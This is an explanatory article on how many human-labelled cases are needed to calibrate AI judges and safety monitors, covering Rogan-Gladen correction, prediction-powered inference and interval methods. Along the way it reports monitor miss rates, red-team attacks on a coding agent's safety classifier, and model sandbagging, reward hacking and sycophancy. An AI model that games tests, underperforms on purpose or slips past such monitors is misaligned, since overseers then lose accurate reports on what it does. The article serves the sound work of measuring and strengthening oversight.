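# How many trusted human labels are needed to tune automated oversight

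## What is tuned, and what is a trusted label?

Automated oversight means using AI models to check the work and conduct of other AI models. Developers rely on it because a company whose coding agents run millions of sessions cannot have people read them all. The checking model also makes mistakes, so its developers adjust it against a small set of cases that people have examined by hand. There is no settled rule for how large that set must be. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other bodies, lists the question among the field's open problems. For their worked example, the researchers chose to label a quarter of the dataset, a share they took from an earlier project.

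### Judges, monitors and proxy rewards

A judge is a model that grades or compares another model's outputs. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom generates test scenarios for a behaviour such as sycophancy, runs them on a target model, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Bloom's main metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 candidate judge models with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the judge and humans ranked the transcripts identically). The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each.

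A monitor scores behaviour for suspicion as it happens and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode", where a classifier decides whether to block a risky action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reasons step by step about the actions the filter flagged, which lowers the figure to 0.4%. However, the two stages together let through 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone.

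A proxy reward is an automated score that stands in for human judgment, and a model is trained to raise it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several such signals at once. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

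The GPT-4o case turned on weights, the usual thing to tune when several scores feed one reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the plainest formula for a reward that comes from a rubric, a written list of $m$ criteria. A verifier model marks each criterion as passed ($v_i = 1$) or failed ($v_i = 0$), and the reward is the share passed:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i$$

Equal weights are a choice like any other, and a team needs labels to find out whether it is a good one.

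The usual adjustment for a judge is a bias correction. If the judge passes too many or too few answers, the team uses labelled cases to work out how far to move the reported average. For a monitor, the usual adjustment is to the threshold for raising an alarm or escalating to a human. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies about the simplest version, in which the monitor raises an alarm the first time a running safety score drops below a single fixed threshold.

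Wording matters to all three. Dubois and colleagues built a judge to detect when an agent refuses a task. When they checked its verdicts, they found that some agents gave up by declaring the task unsolvable, so they added a clause to the rubric counting this as an indirect refusal. The edit changed no numbers, but it was still tuning, and labelled cases had prompted it.

### Why trusted labels are scarce

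A trusted label is a verdict on one case, given by a person or a panel, that the team treats as the truth. This definition leaves aside for now that labellers disagree. The cases with trusted labels make up the gold set. Reviewing cases takes time. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, assembled 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be nearly 500 errors, in a dataset with fewer than 200 unprompted misbehaviours.

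That last number is small because failures are rare. METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, and found only some cases of models giving up early. It then instructed models to misbehave and collected 1,505 transcripts, which it warns may be unrealistic. Similarly, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that five months of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the top severity level, so a team may have no real examples of the worst behaviour to label.

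Some outputs are also hard to check even when the reviewer can see them. METR thinks that certain kinds of sandbagging leave no trace in a transcript. And people in a hurry miss visible problems. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement that argues against manual approval, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Even so, a log of users' "approve" clicks is clearly not a gold set, because a trusted label requires someone who knows what to look for and has time to look.

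### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose a team has 200 transcripts of an AI agent at work, a random sample of last month's sessions, each with a trusted label of harmful or harmless. It wants a judge to report how often the agent misbehaves, and an alarm that calls in a human. It runs one candidate model on all 200, with these (invented) results:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
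| Model flags it | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Model stays silent | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly, here 171 of 180, or 95%, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 5%. Calling the harmful cases "positive" is a convention. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a judge marks answers as right or wrong, and the positive cases are the correct answers.

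Used as a judge, this model would estimate that 12.5% of sessions are harmful, because it flags 25 of 200, but the true rate is 10%. Its overall accuracy is 93.5%, while a model that never flagged anything would score 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about judges that accept nearly every answer, which look accurate whenever most answers are right. Sensitivity and specificity therefore need separate estimates.

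The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of harmful sessions. In the table, 16 of 25 alarms are real. Suppose instead that one session in a thousand is harmful, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 100,000 sessions, the model then catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

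### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Researchers use "calibrate" in two senses. The first is making scores match probabilities, so that about 30% of transcripts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses the word this way. For benchmarks with at least 30 labels, it recommends keeping every available judge and fitting a correction to their combined scores. The second sense is setting a threshold that keeps an error rate under a target, such as false alarms on at most 5% of harmless transcripts. Schirmer and colleagues use the word this way, as does the literature on conformal methods, which give formal guarantees for such thresholds.

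Success at one job does not guarantee success at the other. If each of the team's 200 transcripts gets a score of 0.10, the scores match probabilities perfectly, since 10% of the transcripts are harmful, but no threshold can separate the harmful ones from the rest. Conversely, if the team squares a set of useful scores between 0 and 1, they no longer match probabilities, but squaring the threshold too raises exactly the same alarms.

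Something close to the constant score occurs in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recalibrated judges' ratings of occupational tasks against workers' own ratings and cut the average bias to 0.003 or less. The corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation between individual ratings, and a constant that didn't use the judge's ratings removed the bias about as well. This may be enough for a team that wants only the average, but it would be useless for deciding which transcripts a human should read.

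### Independent draws and exchangeability

Labels on past transcripts carry over to future ones only if the two groups are statistically alike. The simplest such condition is that all transcripts, labelled and future, are drawn independently from the same source. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition, which holds if reordering the labelled and future cases would not change their joint probability. For example, if the team draws 200 transcripts from a pool of 5,000 without putting any back, the draws are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because each draw changes what is left in the pool.

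Exchangeability implies that, if there are no ties, the suspicion score of the next harmless transcript is equally likely to take any of the 181 places in a ranking with the scores of the 180 harmless transcripts. The chance that it ranks highest is therefore 1 in 181, however the scores are distributed.

Real gold sets often violate the condition. METR found its examples partly by searching for odd scores and for words like "cheating" and "hack", so it warns that the frequency of misbehaviour in the dataset does not indicate the base rate. Its transcripts are also clustered, with 10,919 runs across 403 tasks, and a team learns less from twenty attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of twenty tasks.

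Searching for failures is still reasonable, since a random sample may contain almost none. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sets out a weaker condition, that labelled cases be representative within each class. The team could add 60 harmful transcripts from an incident log and still estimate sensitivity, provided those incidents resemble the harmful sessions in ordinary traffic. This requirement is easy to violate. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's monitor comes from 52 real dangerous actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest for a monitor to detect.

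### Fitting, choosing and testing

A team uses labels to fit numbers (a correction, a threshold, a set of weights), to choose between candidates such as rival judge models or drafts of a rubric, and to test the finished system. If the team uses the same labels for all three, the test result will be too good. For example, if 11 judges each agree with humans on exactly 80% of transcripts in the long run, some will score higher than that by chance on a sample of 40 labelled transcripts. If these chance variations are independent, the best of the 11 will on average show nearly 90% agreement, with the excess over 80% due entirely to selecting the top scorer.

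Bloom's developers had 11 judges and 40 transcripts. Judges tend to misjudge the same transcripts, which makes the inflation smaller than in this calculation, but the winner's 0.86 is probably still somewhat too high. Using the same examples for both selection and scoring is common. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that re-scores a judge on the same gold set after every revision, until agreement stops improving or matches agreement between humans. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores improved from 0.756 to 0.795 on the same 81 prompts that were used to select which version of the model to keep.

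Anthropic did this more carefully when the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked its monitor. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the monitor against them, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, a gain that tuning to the test cases cannot explain.

However, separate sets leave few labels for each purpose. If the team splits its 200 transcripts into 100 for fitting, 50 for choosing and 50 for testing, the test set will hold about five harmful ones, and each one will move the measured miss rate by 20 percentage points. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) weighs the information another judge may add to a panel against the labels it uses up for fitting and validation.

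### How many labels, for what?

Suppose the team tunes nothing and uses all 200 labels to test its candidate model. Each estimate has a 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. The interval is 6.6% to 14.9% for the base rate and 2.7% to 9.2% for the false-alarm rate. The miss rate's interval is much wider, 8% to 42%, because only 20 of the transcripts are harmful. So 200 labels may be plenty or far too few, depending on which quantity the team cares about.

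The tolerable error and the confidence matter as much. To estimate a share $p$ to within a margin $w$ on either side takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

labelled cases of the relevant kind, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.28 for 80%. Pinning down a 10% base rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 140 random transcripts. Pinning down a 20% miss rate equally well takes about 246 harmful ones, which means labelling some 2,460 random transcripts at a base rate of 10%, and 246,000 at one in a thousand. With a margin of 10 points, 62 harmful transcripts are enough. With the 5-point margin but only 80% confidence, the number is 105.

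Anthropic's published figures show the same imbalance. The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions, so its interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, and its interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

These intervals all assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. After the work with Apollo, the monitor missed 7% of the attacks across both sets. Anthropic cautions against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious. Labelling ten thousand more of them would narrow the interval around 7%, but would not make it a better estimate of the miss rate for ordinary users.

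## How many labels does it take to correct a judge's scores?

The simplest thing a team can want from a judge is an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. People can estimate that without any judge, by labelling a random sample. If the true pass rate is near two thirds, fixing it to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.05^2} \approx 340$$

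labels. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number, to about 1,370. Comparing two models of this quality to within 5 points takes about 680 labels on each, or usually fewer if both models answer the same questions. Calibrating a judge uses up human labels too, so for a single pass rate 340 is the number to beat.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Write $\theta$ for the true pass rate, $q_1$ for the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of correct answers that it passes) and $q_0$ for its specificity (the share of wrong answers that it fails). The judge passes most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones, so the share it passes is

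$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Lee and colleagues use a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 as their main example. If two thirds of the answers are correct, this judge passes 70% of them, which is close to the true rate. But if 30% are correct it passes 48%, and if 95% are correct it passes 87%. The two kinds of error cancel only when 75% of the answers are correct. A real gap of 65 points between two models would show up as 39 points. Running the judge on more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

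Even when a judge agrees well with people, its verdicts can lead to false conclusions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with no true difference. The judge and humans had a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81, a level conventionally called "almost perfect". Tests on the raw verdicts could still show a significant difference about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

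If the team knows $q_0$ and $q_1$, it can solve the equation above for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the pass rate the judge would give if every answer were wrong, and the denominator rescales the result to the full range from 0 to 100%. In the 200-transcript example, where a "positive" was a harmful session, the model flagged 12.5% of sessions with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The correction gives 0.075/0.75, or 10%, which is the true rate.

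### What the correction costs in labels

In practice the team has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from labelled cases, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. With $n$ judged cases, $m_1$ labelled cases that are truly correct and $m_0$ that are truly wrong, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\,\theta^2 + \frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\,(1-\theta)^2\right]$$

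Here $J$ stands for $q_0+q_1-1$, the denominator of the correction, and the team puts in its estimates for the rates it doesn't know. The first term in the brackets comes from judging a limited number of cases, and it vanishes if judging is cheap enough to make $n$ huge. The other two come from the human labels. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to 5 points, with a true pass rate of two thirds, unlimited judged cases and the labels split equally between correct and wrong answers, gives these totals:

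| Specificity | Sensitivity | Denominator | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 | about 10,200 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.6 | about 760 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.6 | about 540 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8 | about 240 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 100 |

So using a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 takes 540 labels, while people could do the same job directly with 340. At 0.9 on both measures, the judge saves about 100 labels, and at 0.95 it saves 240.

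Most of the variation comes from the denominator, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. The correction divides every error by J, so the number of labels needed grows with $1/J^2$. When J is near zero, the correction no longer works. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge another model's answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. J was estimated at 0.09, with an interval that included zero, and the corrected accuracy could have been almost anything between 0 and 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its interval with any corrected score, and making weaker claims when J is low.

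The table's figure of 540 labels assumes an unlimited number of judged answers. With 10,000 judged answers, the number of labels needed rises to about 590. With 1,000, it rises to about 5,200, because the sampling error in the judge's pass rate, once divided by J, takes up nearly all of the 5-point margin. A benchmark with a few hundred questions can't reach that margin with this judge, however many labels people add.

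Suppose the team with the 200 labeled transcripts runs its judge on every session from the month, and the judge flags 12.5% of them. The same arithmetic gives a corrected rate of 10%, give or take about 4.5 points. The 200 labels alone already gave 10%, give or take about 4.2 points.

Lee and colleagues also give a lower figure of about 200 calibration labels to bring the total length of the 95% interval below 0.1, or 5 points either way, for a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. This figure assumes that the judge passes 30% of answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.7 passes 30% of answers when every one of them is wrong, so the corrected estimate is exactly zero. The method cuts off any part of an interval below zero, which here removes more than half of it. With 200 labels, the published formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13, so even the quoted length looks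 optimistic. Without the cut, the interval would be about 0.3 long. For a pass rate in the middle of the range, the 540 in the table is the better guide.

### When a corrected judge beats the labels alone

Lee and colleagues worked out in general when the correction is worthwhile. They compare two uses of the same random sample of human labels: averaging them directly, or using them to calibrate a judge that then grades an unlimited number of cases. If sensitivity and specificity are both equal to $q$ and the sample is large, the judge gives the lower variance when

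$$\tfrac12 - \sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}$$

Below a $q$ of about 0.85, no value of $\theta$ satisfies this. At 0.9 the judge does better for pass rates between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 for those between 6% and 94%. Even at 0.99 the range is only about 1% to 99%. The failures that matter in oversight may fall outside that range, since they may occur once in a thousand sessions. At that rate, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for every real failure, and a small error in the estimate of that 1% would be larger than the failure rate the team wants to measure.

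Whether a judge is good enough to beat direct labelling depends on the task, so a team can't look it up. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and treated the votes as the truth. None of the seven beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did beat it.

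Correcting a judge's scores with too few labels can make them worse. Lee and colleagues also ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw verdicts gave the right order in none of 100 random splits, and corrected verdicts did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, raw verdicts gave the right order in 86 splits, but corrected verdicts did so in only 46. When the calibration share rose to 40%, corrected verdicts gave the right order in 75 splits and raw verdicts in 61.

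Other methods can get more precise estimates from the same labels. One is to keep the judge's numerical scores, because reducing them to pass or fail loses information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fitted these scores to the human labels and produced intervals nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's, but its estimates were biased when the mix of good and bad answers differed between the labelled and the new cases. Prediction-powered inference combines the direct average with the judge's verdicts, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) works out sample sizes for it.

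### Dividing the labels between right and wrong answers

The variance formula has separate terms for $m_0$ and $m_1$, so a team with a fixed budget can ask how to split it. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot. People first label a few answers of each kind, for example ten correct and ten wrong. The team estimates the judge's two error rates from these, adding one success and one failure to each count so that neither rate comes out as zero. It then divides the full budget in roughly the ratio

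$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde q_0}{1-\tilde q_1}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of all answers, and in the pilot it fails 7 of the 10 wrong answers and passes 9 of the 10 correct ones. The adjusted error rates are 4/12 and 2/12, and a budget of 200 labels splits into 75 wrong answers and 125 correct ones. This split lowers the variance by less than 1% compared with 100 of each.

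The split matters more when one class is rare. For the 200 transcripts, with a 10% base rate, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the best split is about five harmless sessions to each harmful one, which needs some 30% fewer labels than an equal split. Harmless sessions get more of the labels because an error in the false-alarm rate affects the 90% of sessions that are harmless, while an error in the miss rate affects only the 10% that are harmful. A plain random sample, with nine harmless sessions to each harmful one, comes within about 5% of the best split. A team that wants only the average can therefore label at random, but a team that wants the miss rate itself should look for more harmful cases.

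The extra cases must still resemble the harmful sessions in ordinary traffic. If the team labels flagged sessions at a higher rate than unflagged ones, it will overestimate the judge's sensitivity unless it weights the cases to correct for the uneven sampling.

Too few labels in one class can make a judge look much better than it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used 50 hand-labelled examples to check a judge that decides whether citations are real. The judge scored 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%, because only six of the 50 were fabricated. In a second check, on 150 citations chosen to include more fabrications, the judge caught 78% of the 73 fabricated ones. The problem is worse in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), where models screened sentence pairs for faulty test items. On one benchmark,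 the models agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human found 47%.

Correcting a judge's scores can produce impossible rates when one class has few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a production judge found about a fifth of known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can recover a rate from zero flags, because the result would look the same whether the batch had no problems or several that the judge missed.

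With more than two grades, the labels are spread across even more estimates, because the team must estimate how often the judge confuses each grade with every other grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers scored on a six-point scale, with 200 labels for calibration. The correction brought the estimated number of "weak accepts" from 312 to 265, closer to the true 250. But it moved the estimate for "weak rejects" from 322 to 280 when the truth was 300, replacing an overestimate of 22 with an underestimate of 20. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades before correcting.

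People can also choose which cases to label by methods other than random sampling within a class. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tested seven ways of choosing cases to measure how well a judge agrees with human labels. The best made the estimate up to 41% more precise than random choice did.

### Intervals from 15 to 100 labels

Many teams have far fewer than 340 labels, and at that size the usual way of computing an interval fails. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model passes all 20 cases, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times with replacement and measures the spread, has the same flaw because every redraw also contains 20 passes.

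Arawjo tested interval methods on simulated and real evaluation data and built the results into a software package, evalstats. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every test. For yes/no outcomes on paired cases, no bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage, even with 100 cases. In one demonstration with real data, which compared eight prompts on 20 test items, the standard bootstrap interval for the difference between two prompts contained the true value only 88% of the time, and the interval from a more elaborate variant contained it 82% of the time.

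For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval pulls the estimate towards one half, more strongly when $n$ is small. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For the difference between two systems on the same cases, the recommended interval is Bonett-Price, which adds one imaginary case in each direction of disagreement. If system A alone passes six of 30 cases and system B alone passes two, the raw difference is 13 percentage points in A's favour, and the interval runs from about 6 points in B's favour to 31 in A's.

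The package reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition being compared. These are the minimums for an interval to achieve its stated coverage, but the interval is still wide at those sizes. At a pass rate of two thirds, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 15 labels, 16 with 30, and 9 with 100.

Arawjo also advises always correcting the judge's scores, however well the judge agrees with people. Perfect agreement on 30 labels is especially misleading, because software will find no errors to correct. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases for each condition, one with a judge error in each direction, and disclosing them.

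Having more labels than this doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used an audit of 288 labelled rows to correct the difference between two conditions, and the corrected difference could still have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

### Certifying that failures stay below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs good evidence that the failure rate is below a limit, and human labels alone can provide it. If people check 59 random outputs and find no failures, the team can reject a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299 outputs without a failure.

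Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that adds a judge. A "positive" is now a failure, so the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures it flags and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs it flags. The team estimates both from $n_1$ labelled failures and $n_0$ labelled good outputs. It then translates the limit $\alpha$ on true failures into a limit on flagged outputs:

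$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

Finally, it lowers the bar to allow for uncertainty. With $n_J$ judged outputs and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the model, the model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

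Their standard setup has 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a 25% limit on the failure rate. Suppose 20 of the 100 labelled outputs are failures, and the judge flags 18 of these and 8 of the 80 good ones. The limit then translates to 30% of outputs flagged by the judge, and allowing for uncertainty lowers this to 25%. A model has an even chance of passing if its true failure rate is about 18.7%. With the 100 human labels alone, that rate would be about 18%, so the judge adds very little. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 24%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between 18.7% and 24% the "oracle gap", and nearly all of it here comes from having only 100 human labels.

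They also derive the condition under which the judge makes it easier to certify a good model. With a true failure rate of $R$, it is

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{R(1-R)}\left[\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{R} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-R}\right]$$

Rare failures are again the hard case. If a model fails 2% of the time and the limit is 5%, even a judge that flags 90% of failures and only 1% of good outputs does not meet the condition. The team would do better to test the human labels directly.

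In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the test kept wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%. When the judge was strong, it certified more good models than a test using only human labels, though tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better. The 5% is approximate because the derivation relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small. They suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

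### How many labels published judges rest on

The human checks of published judges vary a lot in size, and many are closer to Bloom's 40 transcripts than to the numbers above. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also used 40 items, rated by 19 students. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of 40 cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) checked 198 answers, each with three human ratings. *ProactBench* (2026) checked its GPT-5.4 judge against 258 crowdworker ratings, but that was only about four for each combination of model and test situation, too few to show whether the judge scores some models more leniently than others.

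At the larger end, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had a person relabel 521 fields from bibliography entries, using three possible labels, and the judge agreed with the person on 80% of them. *SciIntBench* (2026) had three people label each of 1,000 responses to requests that test research integrity. Its two judges matched the human majority about 91% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate that rate to within 2 points. Each of the five ways of framing the request had 200 responses, so the margin of error for any one framing is about 4 points. Agreement was lowest for covert requests.

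Most of these checks only measured agreement, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also corrected the judge's scores. Its GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 matches and 91 of 94 non-matches. The researchers applied Rogan-Gladen to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs and included the uncertainty in both error rates in the final intervals. J is 0.84, which is high, but the false-positive rate is estimated from only three mistakes in 94 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If the judge reported matches in 5% of some group of pairs, the corrected estimate would be about 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be zero.

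*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies of medical LLM judges involved no human experts in validation, and another 21 involved one to four.

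## How many human labels can a judge's own verdicts save?

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn how often the judge errs. If people labelled a random sample, their labels also give a direct estimate of the pass rate, which the correction ignores. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses both. It takes the judge's average on many cases and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on a few:

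$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-g_j)$$

Here $g$ is the judge's verdict and $h$ is the human's, each either 1 or 0. $N$ cases have only the judge's verdict and $n$ have both. In the 200-transcript example, the judge flagged 12.5% of the labelled sessions and people found 10% harmful, so the judge overstates the rate by 2.5 points. If it flags 11% of the month's other sessions, the PPI estimate is 11% minus 2.5 points, or 8.5%.

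This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy, sometimes noisier than the human labels alone. The usual remedy is a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j\right)$$

A weight of 0 gives the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The bracket is the difference between the judge's flag rates in the two samples. In the example, the judge flagged more of the labelled sessions (12.5%) than of the rest (11%), so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many harmful sessions, and the estimate should come down a little. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. Here that weight is 0.62, which gives an estimate of 9.1%.

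### The saving depends on correlation

With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged cases, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Without the last factor, this is the variance of the human labels alone. Each label therefore does the work of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, and the judge saves a share $\rho^2$ of them. For yes/no verdicts,

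$$\rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of cases the judge marks positive and $J$ is again sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge in the 200-transcript example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.46. It narrows the margin of error from 4.2 points to about 3.0, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction widened it to 4.5.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Their formulas give these numbers of random labels for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, with unlimited judged cases:

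| | True rate 67%, specificity 0.70, sensitivity 0.90 | True rate 90%, specificity 0.85, sensitivity 0.85 | True rate 10%, specificity 0.95, sensitivity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 342 | 138 | 138 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 555 | 400 | 160 |
| Plain PPI | 254 | 208 | 99 |
| Tuned PPI | 211 | 103 | 74 |

In the middle column, plain PPI needs 70 more labels than direct labelling, which shows why the weight matters. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI always has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen if the judge is imperfect but better than chance, and that tuned PPI is at least as good as either. Lee and colleagues' rule that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity below about 0.85 never beats direct labelling therefore applies to Rogan-Gladen, not to judges in general.

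Rogan-Gladen keeps one advantage because its labels need only be representative within each class. PPI needs labels from a random sample of the cases the team wants to average over, or at least a sample with known selection probabilities. The best weight must also be estimated from the labels, and with few labels that estimate can add noise.

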